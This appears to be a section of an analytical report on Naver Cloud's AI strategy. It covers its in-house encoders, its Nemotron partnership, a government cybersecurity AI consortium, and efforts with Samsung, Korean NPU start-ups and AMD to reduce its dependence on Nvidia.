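In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif and advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage to the third stage (안, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, 2026). The ministry plans to choose the final two at the end of the year, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

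### Building its own encoders

Naver Cloud released its replacement for the borrowed encoders on June 23, 2026, five months after its elimination. NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes how the company trained HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder with about 637 million parameters, from random weights. The encoder learned from about 30 billion Korean and English image-text pairs, counting repeats. CLIP training teaches a network to give each image a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions.

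This teaches an encoder the gist of a picture but not small print or other fine detail. Naver Cloud therefore attached the encoder to a small temporary language model, trained the two together on reading and describing images, and then discarded the language model. The improved encoder went into HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model meant for drones, military vehicles and other systems with little computing power or no outside connection.

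SEED 4B also has a new, independent audio encoder. Naver Cloud trained it on only about 1,000 hours of speech, while OpenAI used millions of hours for the version of Whisper behind the old encoder. Naver Cloud's data came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and a Korean set called Zeroth. LibriSpeech has about 960 hours of training audio, so Korean probably makes up only about 5% of the total.

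Naver Cloud reports that SEED 4B beat 8B Omni on every test in its comparison, despite being half the size. The biggest gain, 51.7 points, was on WeMath, a set of maths problems with pictures. This gain is weak evidence about the encoders because SEED 4B also had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, while 8B Omni's later training relied on worked examples. Gains of 3.7 and 11.3 points on two tests of reading documents and infographics are better evidence. Training the same language model with the old encoder and then with the new one would isolate the encoder's effect.

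The new encoders close only part of the gap that the ministry identified. SEED 4B takes images and sound as input but outputs only text, so it doesn't need the image tokenizer that 8B Omni borrowed. Naver Cloud has shown that it can build this kind of model without outside weights, but it has not yet done so for a model that also generates images and speech.

### HyperCLOVA X and Nvidia's Nemotron

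It is again in question whether Naver Cloud's next large model will use another company's weights. In June 2026 Naver Cloud joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group that helps Nvidia develop open models. The group's main model at the time, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computing power needed to run a large model. Open Source For You's *Nemotron 3 Ultra To Advance NAVER Cloud’s HyperCLOVA X* says that Naver Cloud will use Nvidia's model to improve its own, which could mean fine-tuning Nvidia's weights.

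According to NAVER Cloud (2026), the company trains HyperCLOVA X separately and from scratch, using its own data and know-how from the joint work on Nemotron. Jonathan Cohen, an Nvidia vice president, gave a slightly different account in November, saying that Naver Cloud uses Nemotron's technology, software and datasets and adds Korean data, as iNews24's *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"* (2026) reports. Neither company describes Naver Cloud as starting from Nemotron's weights. Using Nvidia's datasets would still be hard to reconcile with the standard Ryu set in January, which called for data that the team had secured independently. If Naver Cloud publishes the new weights, outsiders can check them with the same comparison that critics used on the vision encoder.

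The new model will have about 500 billion parameters, and Naver Cloud planned to release it in the second half of 2026 to compete with cheap Chinese models, according to 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*. At the end of October, Naver said it was still increasing the model's size, according to ZDNet Korea's *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (2026). Meanwhile, it has added a smaller version of HyperCLOVA X, specialised for search, to its AI Tab search service.

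### The cybersecurity model

On September 3, 2026, the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build AI models for cybersecurity. The three finalists in the main programme, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, also took part in this contest. LG's companies had planned their own bid but joined Naver Cloud on the day applications closed, while SK Telecom brought Upstage into a competing bid (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*).

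The consortium is building two mixture-of-experts models, each of which will have about 700 billion parameters when finished. The attacking model, based on LG's EXAONE, will look for weaknesses and ways to exploit them. The defending model, based on HyperCLOVA X, will try to detect and block the attacks, and the developers will use the results to improve both.

장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, reports that Naver Cloud is training its model from scratch, not from an existing HyperCLOVA X checkpoint (a saved set of weights). It includes security data from the start of pretraining. LG is continuing to train an existing EXAONE model on the security data, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전*. "Based on HyperCLOVA X" thus refers to Naver Cloud's methods and design, while "based on EXAONE" also refers to the weights.

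Most of the computing comes from the companies, chiefly Naver Cloud's 4,000 B200s, which are worth about 200 billion won. The government lends up to 256 GPUs for ten months, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The consortium will use these GPUs, about 6% of the total by number, to prepare data and for training after the main run. A more distinctive public contribution is the records of real attacks that power companies, a financial security agency and other bodies are supplying. The consortium has collected about 830 terabytes of data in all, including data from Naver Cloud and LG. It also wants to record how human experts solve security problems, including their failed attempts, because such records are hard to find online.

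In 박 (2026), *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, asked the government to decide whether it wants to use a domestic foundation model or build a world-class security AI. The two aims compete for computing, because a model built from scratch must be trained on language and programming before security, while a strong open model has already been trained on both. Naver Cloud says Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. The downloaded weights of a foreign model would also keep working in a crisis, but a security agency may reasonably distrust a model whose training data it has never seen. Sung Nako, who leads Naver Cloud's AI development, told 장 that the team would give up some ability in science and maths to do better in security.

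Reports of the consortium's targets differ. According to 박's September 11 report, the goal is to match the world's leading models on ExCyTIn-Bench, in which a model investigates simulated attacks, and CyberGym, in which it reproduces known software flaws. In 장's interview, LG's target on CyberGym is at least 80% of the score of GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model. This may be an interim goal, but it is far lower than matching the leading models.

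Naver Cloud began pretraining before the project officially started. The consortium planned to begin joint work on September 18 and show early results by the end of 2026. The government will review a version with about 300 billion parameters in February 2027, and the project ends that July. This leaves about five months to get from 300 billion to 700 billion parameters, which requires either a new training run or expanding the smaller model. 장 does not report which approach Naver Cloud has chosen.

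The consortium plans to publish the models for commercial use, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (2026). Small Korean security firms could then build products on them without paying for training. But one of the models will have been trained to attack, and the consortium cannot recall its weights after publishing them. The American developer Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1, its model with advanced hacking abilities, because of the risk of misuse. The Korean models will pose the same risk if they reach their targets.

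## Have Korean AI chips reduced Naver Cloud's dependence on Nvidia?

Korean AI chips have so far barely reduced Naver Cloud's dependence on Nvidia. Naver Cloud planned an inference chip, Mach-1, with Samsung Electronics, but the partnership reportedly broke up in 2024, apparently before Samsung had delivered any chips. Naver Cloud also tested Korean start-ups' NPUs, chips that do only neural-network calculations, in a government project. Its main NPU installation was planned to have about as much computing power as one or two of its Nvidia B200 GPUs.

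### Why inference looked like an opening

A language model writes one token at a time, and an ordinary model uses all of its weights for each token. The weights don't fit on the processor itself, so the chip has to read them from memory again every time. At one byte each, the 32 billion parameters of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think take up 32 gigabytes. Nvidia rates the H200's memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, so one reading takes at least

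32 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.0067 seconds.

One user can therefore get at most about 150 tokens a second, however fast the processor calculates. Storing each weight in half the space halves the reading and doubles the limit:

| Bits per weight | Data read per token | Limit for one user on an H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 GB | 75 tokens a second |
| 8 | 32 GB | 150 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 300 |
| 2 | 8 GB | 600 |

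Engineers call this quantisation. It means rounding the weights to coarser values, and too much rounding makes the model's answers worse.

Most of the H200's arithmetic units are idle while data arrives from memory. Each token takes about 64 billion operations, at two per weight, and the H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That would be enough for about 31,000 tokens a second, so a single user takes up about half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A simpler chip with cheaper memory might do the same job for less money and electricity.

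The argument is weaker for a busy service, because a GPU can read the weights once to calculate the next token for many users. On these figures, an H200 could serve about 200 users at once before arithmetic became the limit, ignoring the memory each conversation uses. A cheap inference chip therefore has to compete with a GPU that is serving close to its maximum number of users. Training is even harder for such a chip, because the weights are read once for thousands of tokens, so speed depends on arithmetic and the network between chips.

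### Samsung and Mach-1

Naver and Samsung announced their partnership on December 6, 2022. According to Naver, they signed a memorandum of understanding and formed a task force. Naver would contribute its experience of running large models and its methods for compressing them, while Samsung would contribute its memory technology and chip manufacturing. They planned to start with compression. Naver said its methods already made models run two to three times as fast on GPUs.

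A year later they had a prototype, and Naver Cloud ran HyperCLOVA X on it at a ministry conference on December 19, 2023. The prototype was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to test a design before paying to manufacture it. Asia Economy's *Naver to Complete Its Own AI Semiconductor* reports that chief executive Kim Yuwon said a prototype of the chip itself would be ready within 18 months. Naver Cloud planned to use the chip first and then sell it to other businesses.

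The design replaced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in Nvidia's AI chips, with the low-power kind found in phones. Lee Dong-soo, the Naver Cloud director in charge, said low-power memory would be cheaper because factories can mass-produce it. Naver also claimed eight times the power efficiency of rival products. According to tomaslin (2023) at the research firm TrendForce, the comparison was with Nvidia's H100, and the details remained undisclosed. An FPGA normally uses much more power than a finished chip of the same design, so the figure was probably a projection.

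Samsung named the chip Mach-1 on March 20, 2024, when Kyung Kye-hyun, head of its semiconductor business, presented it to shareholders. Asia Economy's *'1st Place Reclaim' Declared by Samsung Electronics* reports his claim that Mach-1 would cut the memory bottleneck to one-eighth, making low-power memory fast enough for large language models. If the chip had to move only an eighth of the data, memory running at 0.6 terabytes a second could match the 4.8 of Nvidia's H200. Low-power memory can reach 0.6 terabytes a second if enough chips work in parallel.

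Kyung credited "several algorithms" for the reduction but did not say how much came from compressing the model. That share matters because GPUs can run compressed models too, as Naver pointed out in 2022. Going from 16-bit to 2-bit weights would cut the weight data a chip has to read to an eighth without any new hardware, though it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. A fair test would run the same compressed model on both chips, but the companies don't seem to have published one.

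Two days after Kyung's presentation, KED Global's *Samsung to supply $752 million in Mach-1 AI chips to Naver* (2024) reported a deal, although the two companies were still negotiating volume and price. Its unnamed sources said Naver wanted 150,000 to 200,000 chips and Samsung hoped to charge about 5 million won each, a tenth of Nvidia's price, for a total of 750 billion to 1 trillion won. The schedule was also doubtful. KED Global expected Samsung to supply the chips by the end of 2024, but Kyung had said that Samsung would only finish developing the chip by then and have a working system early in 2025, according to Daum's *Samsung to release 'Mach-1' AI chip as soon as early next year*.

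Naver's plan to run AI for Naver Place, its map service, on the chips was reasonable. The company had already replaced an Nvidia-based server with an Intel one in October 2023.

The partners soon quarrelled in public. In late March, Samsung told shareholders about a successor, Mach-2, without mentioning Naver. Lee complained on social media that Naver had proposed and planned Mach-1 but that Naver's name had disappeared, while Samsung officials said the two companies were working well together, according to TweakTown's *Samsung and Naver having issues over the leadership of Mach-1 AI chip*. On April 11, NAVER (2024) announced joint research with Intel, whose Gaudi chips compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

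In September 2024, DIGITIMES's *Samsung splits from Naver on AI accelerator project, pursues independent development* relayed reports that the companies had split, partly over conflicts of interest. Neither company seems to have announced the end of the project or a delivery of chips. Kim's 18 months ended in June 2025. A press report described the large order as under negotiation, and Samsung almost certainly never filled it.

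Samsung's trouble with Naver may not be unusual for custom chips, which depend on one customer staying interested through years of design. SamMobile (2026) relays Korean reports that Samsung has suspended work on a custom chip for Meta at Meta's request.

### The consortium with Sapeon, Rebellions and FuriosaAI

Naver Cloud worked as part of a larger group with Sapeon, another Korean chip designer, which SK Telecom had spun off in 2022. Sapeon's main product, the X330, was an inference NPU that computed four times as fast as its predecessor, according to Asia Economy's *Sapeon Unveils AI Semiconductor 'X330' Four Times Faster... Targeting Data Centers*.

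From May 2023 to November 2025, Naver Cloud led the AI Semiconductor Farm, a project of the ministry and NIPA to install Korean NPUs in Korean clouds and test them on real services. The other operators were NHN Cloud and KT Cloud, and the chip companies were Sapeon, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Consortium "Successfully Completed AI Semiconductor Farm Construction"* describes this joint work but no separate contract between Naver Cloud and Sapeon. Sapeon merged with Rebellions in December 2024, and the combined company kept the name Rebellions.

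Naver Cloud's main target was 3.5 petaflops, or 3.5 × 10^15 operations a second. KT Cloud's was 3.45 and NHN Cloud's was 10, and each of the three would add a secondary installation of 1 petaflop, for a total of 19.95. Asia Economy does not give the number format, which matters because AI chips usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Naver Cloud's 3.5 petaflops would equal about 1.6 B200s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.8 if it is for 8-bit. The entire consortium's NPUs would equal four to nine B200s, while Naver Cloud has thousands of B200s.

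The consortium reached its total. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 국산 클라우드-NPU 연합 생태계 본궤도…정부 육성정책 결실 맺나*, reports that Naver Cloud and FuriosaAI tested a translation and chatbot service for foreign workers, while KT Cloud and NHN Cloud used Rebellions chips for services such as a platform to diagnose and predict brain disease. The Korean chips reportedly performed competitively with foreign GPUs in some trials, but 한 gives no figures. The project showed that the chips could run a service, but it was far too small to replace many GPUs.

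Other companies have been quicker to turn such trials into products. KT Cloud and the hosting company Gabia began renting out Rebellions chips in the first half of 2026, and Samsung SDS planned to offer FuriosaAI's from July. KT Cloud's service, which is for public bodies, was the first of its kind to pass the government's cloud security certification. 한 says Naver Cloud has testing and operating experience but does not list it among the sellers.

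### Memory from SK hynix, GPUs from AMD

In its next Korean chip partnership, Naver Cloud agreed in September 2025 to test new memory products from SK hynix in its data centres. One uses CXL, a type of connection that lets servers add or share memory beyond what fits beside the processor. The other uses processing-in-memory, which does some of the calculation inside the memory chip so that less data has to move. Both address the same bottleneck as Mach-1, but NAVER describes the aim as using GPUs more efficiently and reducing power consumption. Using each GPU more efficiently would lower Naver Cloud's inference costs but would not give it another source of processors.

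An agreement with AMD could reduce Naver Cloud's dependence on Nvidia. AMD (2026) announced on March 18 that it would give Naver Cloud early access to its MI455X GPUs, and that the two companies would adapt Naver Cloud's software to ROCm, AMD's software for programming GPUs. Naver Cloud will also install more AMD CPUs. The announcement gives no quantities or prices. Financial News (2026) described the deal as a chance for Naver to diversify its supply, and Naver's Choi Soo-yeon also mentioned technological diversity. A second supplier would help Naver Cloud bargain with Nvidia and get through shortages, although both suppliers are American.

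The MI455X does contain an important Korean part, Samsung's HBM4 memory, which AMD rates at up to 3.3 terabytes a second per stack. A GPU has several stacks, and at that speed just one is more than two thirds as fast as an H200's entire memory. HBM has become much faster since Naver and Samsung decided not to use it in Mach-1, so a similar chip would now face stronger competition.

### Why Nvidia stayed

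Naver Cloud trains large models, but Korean NPUs have so far been inference chips. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), a state reviewer, raised this problem when it assessed the ministry's proposal for a 940.5 billion won project to develop data centres around Korean AI chips. It found no plan for obtaining training chips and little evidence that the leading products of Rebellions and FuriosaAI were good enough for training. The project's budget fell to 403.1 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project*. KISTEP also noted that 63 companies had sent letters of intent but none had firmly committed to pay.

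Naver Cloud can switch the GPUs it buys for training to inference and back as demand changes. An NPU bought for inference would sit idle when few people were using the service. This flexibility is worth paying for, especially for a company that also rents out its machines.

Software also makes it hard to switch away from Nvidia. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has built up over nearly two decades. To move a model to another chip, engineers need a compiler that translates the model's operations into instructions for that chip. They also have to write fast versions of any operations the compiler handles badly and check that the model's outputs haven't changed. New types of model usually run on CUDA first. 전 (2026), in *엔비디아 '쿠다' 철벽 깬다"…K-NPU, 공공 마중물 타고 비상*, names this software barrier and the lack of reference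 customers as the main difficulties for Korean chip designers.

Customers want proof from large installations, but the Korean chip start-ups need customers before they can build them. *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026) also describes limited experience operating at scale as a major obstacle to winning customers abroad. Naver Cloud could have provided a large installation, but its largest expansion follows an Nvidia blueprint, and Nvidia has become one of Naver's biggest shareholders.

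Supply is a weaker reason to move away from Nvidia. Its products arrive late, as the government's GPU purchases showed, but a buyer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few other suppliers. Korean start-ups have not yet shown that they can deliver that many. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) names Nvidia as the winner from Korea's spending on sovereign AI.

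### The case for Korean NPUs

Those who expect Korean chips to become more widely used point out that inference is a growing part of AI computing. They can also point to Daum, a Korean portal that competes with Naver, which runs the AI summaries in its search results on FuriosaAI's RNGD chip with a language model from Upstage. 정 (2026), in *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다”…'풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*, calls it the country's first commercial service to combine a Korean AI chip with a Korean model.

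FuriosaAI rates the RNGD at 1.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 180 watts, compared with 4.8 terabytes a second and up to 700 watts for an H200. On those figures, the RNGD reads about 20% more data per watt, a useful advantage but much smaller than the eightfold gain claimed for Mach-1. Its price and how fully each chip is used could matter more than this advantage. A 32-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight would fit into the RNGD's 48 gigabytes of memory and produce at most about 47 tokens a second for one user.

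RNGD cards would also be easier to install. Eight of them draw about 1.4 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server, so Naver Cloud could put them in its existing rooms while it builds liquid-cooled ones for Nvidia's next generation. Software is also less of a problem for Naver than for most clouds, because it designs its own models and runs services such as AI Tab for large numbers of people. It could adapt one model to the chip and spread the cost over many requests. Customers who rent computing power bring many kinds of models and would need much broader software support.

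The government is trying to create the missing demand. It will run generative AI and specialised AI agents for civil servants on Korean NPUs and compare their performance and cost with those of its GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. If the ministries publish the cost per token under normal use, Naver Cloud will be able to decide whether to move some of its own inference off Nvidia using better evidence than the trials of 2023 to 2025 provided.
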